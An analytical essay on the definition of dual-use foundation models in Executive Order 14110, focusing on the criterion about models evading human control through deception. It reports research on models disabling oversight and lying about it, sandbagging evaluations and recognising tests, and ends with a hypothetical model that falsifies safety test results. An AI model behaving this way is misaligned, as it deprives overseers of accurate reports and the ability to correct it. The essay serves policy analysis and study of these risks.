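# The capability criteria in Executive Order 14110's definition of dual-use foundation models

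## The 2023 executive order and its definition

Executive Order 14110 was a presidential directive on the development and use of artificial intelligence in the United States. President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it on 1 November. Its thirty-nine pages covered safety as well as subjects such as competition, workers' rights, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

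Section 3 of the order contains thirty-three definitions, and section 3(k) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose AI model that performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gives three examples. Such a model might make it much easier for non-experts to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (the weapons criterion). It might enable powerful cyber attacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws (the cyber criterion). Or it might permit the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation (the evasion criterion). The definition determined which developers had to report to the federal government, but the order used a threshold of computing power in its place until officials could write something more precise.

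Governments worried about weapons and hacking long before AI. The evasion criterion differs from the others because it concerns human control over the technology itself. It has only fourteen words about control and deception, which readers can take as a sign that the White House understood the risk of losing control of advanced AI, or as a phrase that somebody added to a list. Deciding between those readings requires examining the relevant law, the meaning of the terms and how much a definition can prove.

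### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written instruction by which a president directs the government. The Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, but everyone accepts that the power exists. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. As head of the executive branch, Biden could direct the Secretary of Commerce, but he needed further authority to make private companies hand over information. For the reporting duty, he invoked the Defense Production Act, a statute that gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defence.

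A president also cannot use an order to spend more than Congress has appropriated, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024). Biden acknowledged this limit in section 13 of the order, which made all of its instructions subject to existing law and available funds. Under the same section, the order created no rights that anyone could enforce in court against the government, so a citizen who thought an agency had ignored the order could not sue under it.

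Any later president can repeal an executive order, and this weakness mattered most in the end. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a rule about notices to workers. In 1992, George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed this in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked the 2001 order in 2009.

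Executive Order 14110 lasted just under fifteen months. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked it in a list of seventy-eight executive actions. Trump gave no reason specific to AI, and his opening section is about diversity programmes, the border, and the cost of climate policy and regulation. The revocation is therefore poor evidence that the new administration had considered and rejected the three criteria. It also did not immediately undo everything agencies had done while the order was in force. Trump told two of his policy directors to review those actions and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. Federal policy returned to one of the three capabilities in June 2026, when Executive Order 14409 created a category of "covered frontier model" that depends on a classified test of cyber capability.

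### The vocabulary

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that has learned from broad data and that people can adapt to many different tasks. Unlike a spam filter, which does one task, OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 could do many passably, including some for which nobody had explicitly trained it, and users could switch tasks by typing a different request.

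A parameter is a number in a model that is adjusted during training and helps determine the model's output for a given input. The order's definition requires "at least tens of billions" of parameters, so GPT-3, which has 175 billion, would have met this requirement.

Most of these numbers get their values through self-supervision, which *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey of the field, describes as learning from raw, unlabelled data by predicting what is missing. A training program might hide the last word of "the capital of Peru is Lima", have the model guess it, adjust the parameters towards the right answer, and repeat this over an enormous body of text. Because nobody has to label the examples by hand, the data can be very broad, and nobody chooses each skill the model picks up. A model that gets better at predicting chemistry textbooks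 will learn some chemistry, whether or not its developer intended it to. This is a decent reason for officials to define a class of models by what they can do, since the developer's purpose may be a bad guide to their abilities.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Multiplying two decimal numbers counts as one operation. The order's temporary reporting threshold for most models was 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which a machine performing 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second would reach in about eleven and a half days. Officials can estimate training compute before a model exists, but they can test its capabilities only afterwards.

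Red-teaming is structured testing in which people deliberately attack a system to find its flaws. For example, a chemist might pose as an amateur and try to get past a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent. The order's definition covers misuse as well as "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", which can occur without a malicious user.

Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that over thirty governments and international bodies helped guide, describes the usual test, in which some people get the model, others get only a baseline such as the internet, and their results are compared. A model's high score on a virology exam does not establish uplift, because the model may add little if a search engine would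 have served a novice equally well or if the hard part is the manual work in a laboratory.

Misuse is harm that a person brings about by using a model, as when a criminal has a chatbot write ransomware.

Loss of control is harder to define. It generally means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, but sources disagree on how severe the situation must be. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which a system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, which applies once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. For example, an AI system might copy itself to a rented server and keep running after its developer switches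 off the original. This counts as loss of control under the broader definition, but under the narrower one it counts only if finding and deleting the copy is impossible or extremely costly. Experts also disagree about how likely the severe cases are. Some think human extinction is a plausible result, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

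Both works distinguish active loss of control, in which the system's own behaviour undermines oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer supervise them in practice. A bank moves towards the passive form if it lets an opaque model approve every loan until no employee can explain or overrule the decisions. The evasion criterion refers to deception and obfuscation, which fit the active form much better.

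Misuse and loss of control can also overlap. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone might deliberately build or instruct a system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that AI systems should be free of restrictions.

Finally, a capability is what a model can do when someone makes it try, and a propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. In one set of laboratory tests that Bengio and colleagues report, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some of the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. This is fair evidence of a capability, at least in a simple setting, but much weaker evidence of how the same models would behave on an ordinary task without that instruction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) frames the question about propensity as how often,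 and why, AI systems use the capabilities that undermine control.

In cases of misuse, a person supplies the motive, so officials mostly need to worry about the model's capabilities. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on power-seeking in AI models, treats loss of control as requiring both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control. It lists deception as a capability and power-seeking as a propensity. Bengio and colleagues also require a deployment that gives the system the access and opportunity to do harm. A model that deceives very well in a sealed test, and never elsewhere, would be alarming but would not by itself amount to a loss of control.

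### AI in October 2023

When Biden signed the order, OpenAI's GPT-4 was seven months old and ChatGPT had been public for less than a year. Most people who used these models typed a question and read an answer. Software that could carry out long tasks on its own worked poorly. Even at the start of 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents could reliably complete only coding tasks that would take a human programmer less than ten minutes. The first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, was days away. Its declaration named misuse, issues of control and cybersecurity among the risks from the most capable general-purpose systems, so Biden's drafters were not alone in considering control that autumn. They were also writing for models that nobody had built yet. *Executive Order 14110* told the Department of Energy to develop tools that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of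 what AI systems could do. Bengio and colleagues call the problem officials face in such cases an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed. It would be unfair to fault the drafters for lacking the test results and incidents of 2026, but one can still ask whether their wording left room for them.

### Awareness, understanding and priority

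A definition like the one in section 3(k) might show that officials had heard of a risk, that they understood how it would arise, or that they prioritized it. People who cite the order often conflate these claims.

If a city's fire code lists faulty wiring among the causes of fire, the city had evidently heard of faulty wiring. If the code also limits the current that a wire of a given thickness may carry, the city probably knew that overloaded wires get hot. To judge whether the city cared, one would look at its budget for inspectors.

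The same goes for AI. The order's wording is almost enough to show that officials were aware of a harm. Showing that they understood it requires some evidence that they could trace how a model's capability might lead to that harm, and could distinguish, for instance, a model that deceives because its user asked it to from one that does so unprompted. Their priorities show in the deadlines they set, the staff and money they assigned, the duties they placed on companies, and what they chose to do first when they could not do everything.

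None of the three guarantees the next. An official can copy a phrase from a briefing without knowing the mechanism behind it. A specialist in an agency can understand a risk very well and never get a budget line for it. An administration can even prioritize a danger it understands badly, if the danger is frightening enough.

If Executive Order 14110 was written the way most orders are, the wording of section 3(k) is weak evidence of what Biden himself thought about deceptive AI. It is better evidence of what a few drafters thought and of what the officials who reviewed their work were willing to accept. Richards describes the usual process, drawing on a scholar's interviews with former officials. An agency or White House official writes a first draft, the Office of Management and Budget circulates it to the interested agencies, and they argue over the exact wording, commonly through at least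 three drafts. Justice Department lawyers then check that the order is legal. Presidents seldom take a direct part before the text reaches them for signature, although important orders have sometimes skipped the usual steps.

Section 3(k) does not explain how a model would come to evade human control. This is only slight evidence that its drafters did not know, because a legal definition is meant to separate what a rule covers from what it does not, and drafters have good reasons to keep it short. A legal definition of a firearm, for example, does not need to explain ballistics.

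## What the definition covers, clause by clause

Section 3(k) of Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), consists of one long sentence and one short one. A close reading can establish which models the definition covers and which distinctions it draws, but not the reasons for those distinctions or whether anyone argued over a particular word.

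### A description and a capability test

The definition first describes the model, which must be trained on broad data, contain at least tens of billions of parameters and be applicable in a wide range of contexts. The model also "generally uses self-supervision". The word "generally" loosens this requirement, so a developer could hardly avoid meeting it by labelling some of the training data by hand.

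The rest of the sentence is the capability test, which covers models that perform very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious danger. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes this as a capability threshold combined with a risk threshold. Beating every human at chess would not meet the test because chess is harmless, and neither would giving a useless recipe for a nerve agent, because that is poor performance at a dangerous task.

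A model has to satisfy both the description and the capability test, because the definition joins them with "and". The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, kept the "and" when it restated the conditions in a request for public comment in the Federal Register (2024). The definition therefore excludes a very large chatbot with no dangerous skills, as well as a small program that is very good at designing nerve agents but does nothing else.

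The descriptive terms are less precise than they look. Literally, "tens of billions" of parameters suggests at least 20 billion, but it came to be read as at least 10 billion. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) treated models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as outside the definition, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) also put the floor at 10 billion. A 15-billion-parameter model would therefore meet the size criterion on the government's reading, though its developer could argue that the literal wording excludes it.

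The order also has no rule for counting parameters in models that use only some of them at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, each piece of text passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Suppose such a model contains 60 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion for any one word. The order's word "contains" favours counting all 60 billion, which would put the model above the floor. But the amount of computing needed to train and run it depends mostly on the 6 billion, so a developer could reasonably call it a small model.

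The order sets no numerical threshold for "broad data". Gupta and colleagues complain that policy documents fail to define how much data is "large", which leaves companies room to argue that a rule does not apply to them. "Broad" refers to variety rather than quantity, but the problem is similar. For example, a model trained on every chemistry paper ever published has learned from a lot of data about one subject, and it is unclear whether that data is broad.

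### The open list

The three criteria follow the words "such as by", which in ordinary English introduce examples, so a model could pass the capability test without meeting any of the criteria. For example, a model might be able to identify the few electrical substations a saboteur would have to blow up to black out half the country. It would not help anyone build a nuclear bomb or break into a computer, and it would not evade human oversight, but it would perform very well at a task that seriously threatens national security.

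The definition joins its examples with "or", so a model needs to match only one of them to pass the capability test. It would still have to meet the rest of the definition.

Because the list is open, the drafters could have cut any one of the examples (weapons, cyber attacks or the evasion of human control) and the definition would still have covered much the same models. The examples therefore show which dangers the drafters thought worth naming, but they are weaker evidence that the drafters expected any particular example to decide a case.

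All three were also partly guesses about the future. Three days after Biden signed the order, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published expert notes on it titled *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). In them, Paul Scharre, CNAS's director of studies, called the three "somewhat speculative." He added that the best models of the time had shown early signs of such abilities.

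### Modification and safeguards

The definition covers a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous performance. Companies commonly train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Without the phrase "could be easily modified to exhibit", a developer could have cited those refusals as evidence that its model did not exhibit such performance.

Scharre explains why the drafters needed the clause. Training a foundation model can take thousands of advanced chips and tens of millions of dollars, but someone can often remove the model's refusals with a little extra training that costs a few hundred dollars. This is possible because training a model to refuse a question does not necessarily erase what it has learned about the answer.

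The problem is worst when a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), because anyone can then download and alter the model. NTIA notes that people can also get round the protections of a closed model, for example with cleverly worded prompts. But a company that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor requests and screen the data customers use for additional training. Once weights are published, the developer can do neither for downloaded copies, may never learn that somebody has altered one, and cannot feasibly take the weights back.

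The clause covers modifications that add skill as well as those that remove refusals. If a model that is mediocre at finding software flaws could easily be made excellent by training it on thousands of worked examples, it already meets the definition, even if no one has done the training. The order does not define "easily". A modification that takes an afternoon and a few hundred dollars surely counts, while one that takes a specialist team six months and a secret collection of laboratory records probably does not, and many cases fall in between. A modification can also become easier over time. NTIA's request for comment in the Federal Register mentions the "continually shrinking" amount of computing needed to adapt these models, so a model that was hard to modify in 2023 might have met the definition later without any change to the model or the order.

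Another uncertainty comes from the order's separate definitions of "AI model" and "AI system". A model is one component of a system, which may also include other software. Section 3(k) covers models. Suppose a model becomes highly capable at hacking only after somebody connects it to a program that scans networks and another that runs attack code. The system is plainly dangerous, but it is unclear whether connecting the tools counts as modifying the model, because its parameters have not changed.

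Under the final sentence of section 3(k), a model still meets the definition if its users receive it with technical safeguards that "attempt to prevent" them from exploiting its unsafe capabilities. This overlaps with the modification clause but also covers models that outsiders cannot easily modify. For example, a company might keep its model on well-guarded servers and use a filter to block questions about pathogens. Outsiders would never see the model do anything dangerous, but it would still meet the definition because it has the ability. A rogue employee could switch the filter off, and someone who stole the weights could run the model without it.

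Removing a dangerous ability differs from adding a safeguard that blocks its use. NTIA describes one possible protection for open models, in which the developer weakens a model's ability to produce dangerous information before publishing the weights. If this worked, the model would no longer perform well at the dangerous task, so it would fall outside the definition unless someone could easily restore the ability.

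These two provisions are the best evidence in section 3(k) that its drafters understood the technology. The drafters based the definition on what someone could get out of a model rather than on what it does for its customers. Somebody who had only used a chatbot might well miss that distinction and think that a model which refuses to discuss nerve agents is safe.

### The weapons criterion

The first example is a model that substantially lowers "the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Here the drafters were more concerned with how many people could get such a weapon than with how terrible the worst one could be. A model that helped a professional virologist make a virus more contagious might not lower any barrier for non-experts. It could still meet the capability test, but only because the examples are not exhaustive.

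The criterion's four verbs, "design, synthesize, acquire, or use", are joined by "or", so help with a single stage could be enough. For example, a model that was useless at chemistry could still meet the criterion if it was good at helping a novice obtain a ready-made toxin.

Help with one stage of making a weapon can leave the others as hard as before. NTIA points out that information about how to design a weapon may not be the highest barrier, since someone still has to make the pathogen, toxin or chemical agent, which takes expertise and laboratory equipment. Similarly, a novice with a flawless design for an atomic bomb would still lack enriched uranium. It is therefore hard to say whether a model that removes only the easiest obstacle has lowered the barrier "substantially". NTIA also recommended that future analysis consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks separately,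 whereas the order's definition used one standard for all of them.

"Substantially" implies a comparison, but the order does not specify the baseline or how large the difference must be. Suppose one novice in a thousand could make a working weapon with a search engine, and three in a thousand could with a model. The model has tripled the number of successes, which sounds substantial, but 997 novices in every thousand still fail. The same model looks worse when the baseline is a novice with no help at all, and may look harmless when it is a novice with last year's model.

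In its own report, NTIA set a baseline by excluding risks that exist equally with other technologies, such as internet search engines. Gupta and colleagues want a similar comparison, and note that scientists have used computers to help discover drugs since the 1980s. This reading is sensible, and it makes the criterion depend on uplift, which researchers can at least try to measure. But NTIA chose it nine months after the order, and section 3(k) did not require it.

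### The cyber criterion

The second example is more specific about method. The model must make powerful cyber attacks possible by means of "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", and the attacks must work on many different targets.

Discovery and exploitation are different skills. A model that reads the code of a login page and notices that the program never checks the password's length has discovered a vulnerability. It exploits the vulnerability only if it then produces an overlong password that gives an attacker control of the machine. The definition joins the two words with "and", so a model that can only discover vulnerabilities does not match the example.

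There was a good reason to include both vulnerability discovery and exploitation. Defenders also need to find flaws, and elsewhere in the same order Biden told the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security to test AI for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in government software. A criterion that mentioned only discovery would have described a tool the government itself was trying to get.

The word "automated" seems to exclude a model that only teaches people how to hack, as a textbook does. It is unclear how much of the work the model must do alone. Most people would call an attack automated if a person only had to approve each step, but they might not if the person had to fix the model's code every few minutes. The requirement of a wide range of targets would exclude a model that could break into only one brand of router.

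Unlike the weapons criterion, the cyber criterion does not mention non-experts. A model that amateurs could not operate would still meet it if it let an intelligence service's best hackers attack a hundred networks at once. The drafters apparently worried about how powerful and widespread a cyber attack could be, whoever launched it, rather than about who could gain the capability, as they did with weapons.

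The wording leaves out some attacks that people might expect it to cover. An email that tricks an employee into revealing a password exploits a person and need not involve a software flaw. NTIA still discussed such emails as part of offensive cyber operations, and thought that help with writing them might be the most significant cyber risk that open models added in the near term. A model that was very good at writing them would meet the definition, if at all, only through the general capability test.

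### Three invented models

An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on biological data would not meet the definition, even if it were better than any other tool at designing toxins and a novice could use it. It has too few parameters, and it would probably also fail the requirements for broad training data and wide applicability. Enlarging it to 12 billion parameters would meet only the parameter requirement.

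Officials recognized this awkward result. NTIA wrote that sufficiently capable biological design tools "of any scale" belonged in the discussion because of their potential use in weapons. The order partly addressed the problem by setting a lower computing threshold for reporting on models trained mainly on biological sequences. In the CNAS notes, Tim Fist explained this threshold as an attempt to cover narrow biology models, and pointed to research showing that people could run a system for finding medicines "in reverse" to find poisons. The toxin model might therefore have been subject to reporting as a potential dual-use foundation model if its developer had used enough computing, even though it didn't meet the definition of one.

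The second invented model has 70 billion parameters, can discuss almost anything, and is free for anyone to download. It refuses to help with weapons. For $400, a graduate student trains the refusals away, and the model then coaches novices through most of the work of making a biological weapon. The model met the definition even before the student changed it, because it could easily be modified to do this. If removing the refusals had revealed only what is in a school textbook, the model would not have met the definition, despite its size and open weights.

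The third model has 400 billion parameters and runs only on its developer's servers. When the developer's staff test it without its filters, it finds and exploits flaws in most of the software they give it. The public version blocks any request to do this. The model meets the definition because it has the ability, and the filters do not exempt it, even if nobody outside the company has ever got past them.

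### Vague terms and a fixed floor

The week the order was signed, the law firm Covington wrote that the definition was clearly meant for a particular set of models but left some doubt about how the government would decide which ones qualified, and the firm advised companies to ask.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a vague rule like this one leads cautious companies to do more than they must, while others break it by accident and face punishment. Nobody can determine whether a model performs at a "high level" on dangerous tasks as definitively as they can count the operations used to train it. Good tests of general-purpose models are notoriously hard to write, and they come too late to help anyone oversee a model's training. The order's temporary computing threshold avoided most of these problems for reporting purposes, but it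 measured something other than danger.

The parameter floor can be criticised for the opposite reason, that it is definite but wrong. Gupta and colleagues argue that small models can match large ones in narrow and possibly risky areas, given the right data. Their main example is a test in which a model must mark the object in a picture that a phrase describes. A specialised model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 out of 100, against 73.4 for a general one with 3 billion. This shows that size is a poor guide to skill at a particular task. It is much weaker evidence that a small model could help a novice with a weapon, because that involves many different tasks. Both models are also far below the order's floor.

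NTIA acknowledged that excluding smaller models was a limitation of its own report, because many highly capable open models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and better designs let such models match older, larger ones. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warns that overly narrow definitions leave risky systems outside the rules meant for them.

Another problem with the size floor is that it can only exclude models, because the definition joins its criteria with "and". Harmless small models already fail the capability test, and narrow ones fail the requirement of wide applicability, so the floor changes the result only for small models that are both general-purpose and dangerous. The floor is convenient, though, because a student who builds a 1-billion-parameter chatbot can know that it is outside the definition without first testing whether it can design a nerve agent. This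 was a defensible trade-off in 2023, when the models that worried officials were all very large.

The argument for the vaguer wording is that precise technical rules go out of date. Vivek Chilukuri, who directed the technology and national security programme at CNAS, made this argument about the order's general principles, and accepted that they would be ambiguous as a result. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives the example of American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s, which depended on how many millions of theoretical operations a machine could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon exceeded the limit, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective at best for several years.

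A broad definition can stay current if an agency supplies the details and updates them, which is roughly what Biden asked the Commerce Department to do. Without amending section 3(k), officials could have decided that "high levels of performance" or "easily modified" meant something different in 2026 than in 2023. But the requirement of "at least tens of billions" of parameters would still have excluded a model with 8 billion.

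## The criterion on deception and human control

The evasion criterion covers models "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The noun "evasion" needs no subject, so the drafters didn't have to specify who does the evading.

The criterion can be read in two ways. On the misuse reading, a person uses a model to escape oversight, such as a smuggler who has it write false papers to get uranium past customs. On the loss-of-control reading, the model itself escapes the control of the people responsible for it, for instance by behaving well whenever its developer tests it and differently afterwards. The choice matters because only the loss-of-control reading would show that the White House was thinking about AI systems that act against the wishes of everyone in charge of them.

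### Who evades whom

The verb "permitting" fits the misuse reading slightly better, because tools permit people to do things, and it sounds odd to say that a model permits its own escape. But in the full sentence, the subject of "permitting" is arguably the model's skill at a dangerous task, and a skill can permit its owner to do something, as a spy's perfect accent permits her to pass as a native.

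The words "human control or oversight" favour the loss-of-control reading. Most people would say that a smuggler who fools a customs officer has evaded customs. They would have no reason to add "human", because people assume customs officers are human. The word makes much more sense if the thing under control is a machine.

The surrounding text supports the misuse reading. Courts often interpret an unclear item in a list by looking at its neighbours, and the weapons and cyber criteria both suggest a person who wants to do harm. The last sentence of section 3(k) also refers to safeguards meant to stop "users from taking advantage of the relevant unsafe capabilities". If the evasion criterion is about loss of control, that sentence has little relevance to it, because a filter on users' requests would not stop a model from misleading its own developer. Perhaps the drafters meant misuse throughout,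 or perhaps they wrote the sentence with weapons and hacking in mind and did not adjust it for the evasion criterion. They could have distinguished the two, since the order's definition of red-teaming lists undesirable system behaviours separately from misuse.

In July 2024, two parts of the Commerce Department interpreted the phrase differently. NTIA explained in an endnote that the phrase referred to the "as-yet speculative" risk of AI systems evading human control. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a draft guide for developers, listed "aid deception and obfuscation" among the ways people might deliberately misuse models.

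The Institute's list is weaker evidence for the misuse reading than it looks. The order treats deception as a means of evading control, but the Institute left out control and treated deception as the harm itself, which could cover an ordinary scam. Later in the draft, the Institute advised developers to consider misuse involving weapons, cyber attacks and sexual abuse imagery, but did not mention deception. The digital rights group CDT (2024) repeated the longer list in its comments and objected that a focus on intentional misuse was too narrow. The second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), dropped deception and obfuscation from the list and excluded accidental harms in a footnote. Officials may have decided that the phrase did not belong under misuse, or they may just have been tidying the text.

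The loss-of-control reading seems somewhat more likely from the wording alone, mainly because of the word "human". But a 2023 paper on AI regulation uses a nearly identical phrase, and it is probably a better guide to what the drafters meant than the clause's grammar. The clause may also cover both cases, since a person could instruct a model to escape its developer's control.

### A capability without a motive

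The definition in Section 3(k) depends on whether a model performs very well at dangerous "tasks". This wording suits the weapons criterion, because an examiner can ask a model to plan the production of a nerve agent and then grade the plan. It suits the criterion on human control less well, because people do not normally set a model the task of escaping human control.

A researcher can turn the criterion into a test. For example, she might tell a model to do a forbidden side task while a monitor watches, repeat this a thousand times, and count how often the monitor misses it. If the monitor misses it 900 times, the model is very good at evasion, but the researcher still does not know whether it would ever do a forbidden side task without being told to.

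The criterion covers only capability, one of the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues consider necessary for loss of control. It omits the propensity to use the capability and a deployment that provides the opportunity. This gap hardly matters if the criterion is read as addressing misuse, because the user supplies the motive, but it is serious if the criterion is read as addressing loss of control. Bengio and colleagues divide opportunity into the importance of the systems that the AI can affect, its access to resources, and its permission to act. A customer service chatbot has much less opportunity to copy itself than a model with free access to a cloud computing account, even if both are equally capable of deception.

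*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how misaligned motive, harmful capability and the ability to evade monitoring combine. It scores models on each and multiplies the three scores. If each score ran from 0 to 1, a model with 0.9 for capability and evasion but 0.1 for motive would get 0.081, while a model with 0.9 for all three would get 0.729. Under Section 3(k), however, skill at evasion can be enough to meet the capability criterion, and none of the examples refers to motive.

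The researchers then put 13 models through 400 simulated cases in which a model failed if it completed a harmful objective without a monitor noticing. The models' overall scores had a correlation of 0.84 with their average failure rates, but this probably overstates how well the method predicts failure, because the researchers built the scenarios from the same motives, capabilities and evasive behaviours they had scored. GPT-5.2 failed less often than Gemini 3 Pro even though the two had similar capabilities, which is decent evidence that capability alone is a poor predictor of failure.

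There is still a good case for regulating capability alone. Officials can specify a task and a passing mark, and *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, although they go out of date quickly. A model's propensities are less stable than its capabilities. A developer might find a model honest, then retrain it to please customers and make it less honest. Someone who steals the weights could change its behaviour on purpose. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now regularly recognise that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

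Two months before the order, *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) similarly argued that regulators should treat any AI system capable of deception as at least "high risk", with requirements for risk assessment and human oversight.

The argument against a standard based on skill at deception is that the skill may be harmless if a model never uses it to escape human control. Many legitimate tasks involve deception, and a model that can write a convincing liar in a novel or bluff at poker has some of the relevant skill. As models improve, most of the leading ones might meet the standard, which would then no longer help officials identify the dangerous ones. The standard could also miss a model that deceives poorly but has a strong tendency to resist correction and access to a power grid.

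Capability tests can also fail. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. This is a particular problem for the evasion criterion, because the model best at deceiving its examiners may score low on deception.

Capability alone was a reasonable basis for a definition whose main consequence was a duty to report. A company with a capable but well-behaved model would only have to do some paperwork. Banning the model on the same evidence would be harder to justify.

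### What deception and obfuscation leave out

The order defines neither "deception" nor "obfuscation". Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Their definition does not require an AI system to have beliefs or desires, so an official could apply it without deciding whether a model can intend anything. It also excludes mere errors, such as a chatbot getting a date wrong. Obfuscation, in ordinary English, need not involve a false statement, since a model could report everything accurately but bury one alarming line in a ten-thousand-page log.

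Both words describe a model that hides something, but a system could also escape human control in ways that need no hiding.

When NTIA explained the criterion, it added self-replication, which the White House had not mentioned. A model that copied itself to a rented computer could be hard to shut down even if everyone knew where the copy was. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models could not reliably complete key steps in self-replication, such as passing the identity checks required to rent cloud computers.

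A model could also defy people openly. An AI system that ran a dam might refuse to hand back control and threaten a flood, and its operators would know what it was doing. A model could also commit sabotage, which Huang and colleagues list separately from deception and define as direct interference with control mechanisms. This would include deleting the monitoring software in full view of the staff.

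Acquiring resources might look innocent. For example, a trading model could make so much money that its owner keeps giving it more capital, staff and permissions, until switching it off would bankrupt the firm. Uuk and colleagues focus their review on systems that seek power in ways like this, though their definition also covers loss of control caused by a model that is merely unpredictable.

Finally, passive loss of control can happen gradually, without any model escaping or deceiving anyone. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, describes an account in which control erodes through drift, dependency and the displacement of people from the systems that govern their lives. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes gradual emergence as the most likely course.

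These omissions had limited legal effect, because the three criteria are only examples and a model could still meet the general capability test. Some of the other routes would probably also involve deception, since a model that copied itself secretly would have a better chance of surviving. The drafters deserve little blame for leaving out gradual dependence, because Bengio and colleagues mostly set it aside in their discussion of loss of control more than two years later. But the omissions suggest that the drafters had a fairly specific danger in mind.

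### Compared with loss of control

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of loss of control. A 2025 review by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that existing definitions differed over how intelligent the system must be, whether the people involved lose control or oversight, and whether they can get it back. Definitions from other industries were little help, since in aviation the term can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in car safety it can refer to a skid.

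Oversight is different from control. A guard who can watch a factory's robots but cannot stop them has oversight without control. Section 3(k) refers to evading "human control or oversight", so a model that could reliably hide its actions might meet the criterion even if its supervisors could switch it off at any time.

This makes the criterion much broader than what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *SysAdmin* also reserves the term for situations in which people cannot reliably adjust a system's behaviour through oversight, intervention, correction or shutdown, and distinguishes these from individual cases of unsanctioned behaviour in controlled settings.

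In another respect the criterion is narrower, because it specifies the means. The definitions in *SysAdmin* and by Bengio and colleagues would cover a system that nobody could stop, even if it had never deceived anyone. Bengio and colleagues separately list seven capabilities that could contribute to loss of control. The criterion clearly matches two, deception and oversight evasion, but does not mention others, such as acting autonomously over long periods or knowing when a test is under way.

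Stix and colleagues address the disagreement over severity by proposing three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers harmful events that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control covers very damaging events that they can contain only with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control covers permanent catastrophes such as human extinction. The evasion criterion could apply to a model capable of causing any of these if the risk to security, the economy or public health was serious.

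*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes much further in the other direction. It defines control in terms of people setting and achieving goals, and concludes that people can already lose some of that control to AI far below superintelligence (AI that greatly surpasses human abilities). This definition would be a poor trigger for federal reporting because it could apply to much ordinary software, though it may be a useful way to think about human freedom.

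### A hidden test failure

Suppose an electricity company has an AI model write software that controls its grid. The model runs 200 safety tests on its work and one fails. Nobody has told it to conceal anything, but it edits the results, and its supervisors read that all 200 passed. This is plausible, since Park and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which simple AI agents learned to play dead so that a safety test would not detect and remove them.

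On the loss-of-control reading, this case fits the criterion almost perfectly, because the model has evaded human oversight through deception and the software could endanger the public. But one success does not establish that the model performs at a "high level", since its supervisors might catch the same trick nine times in ten.

If the criterion is read as covering only misuse by people, the incident does not match it, because no person has evaded anything. The incident would still be a warning that the model could hide test failures for someone who asked it to.

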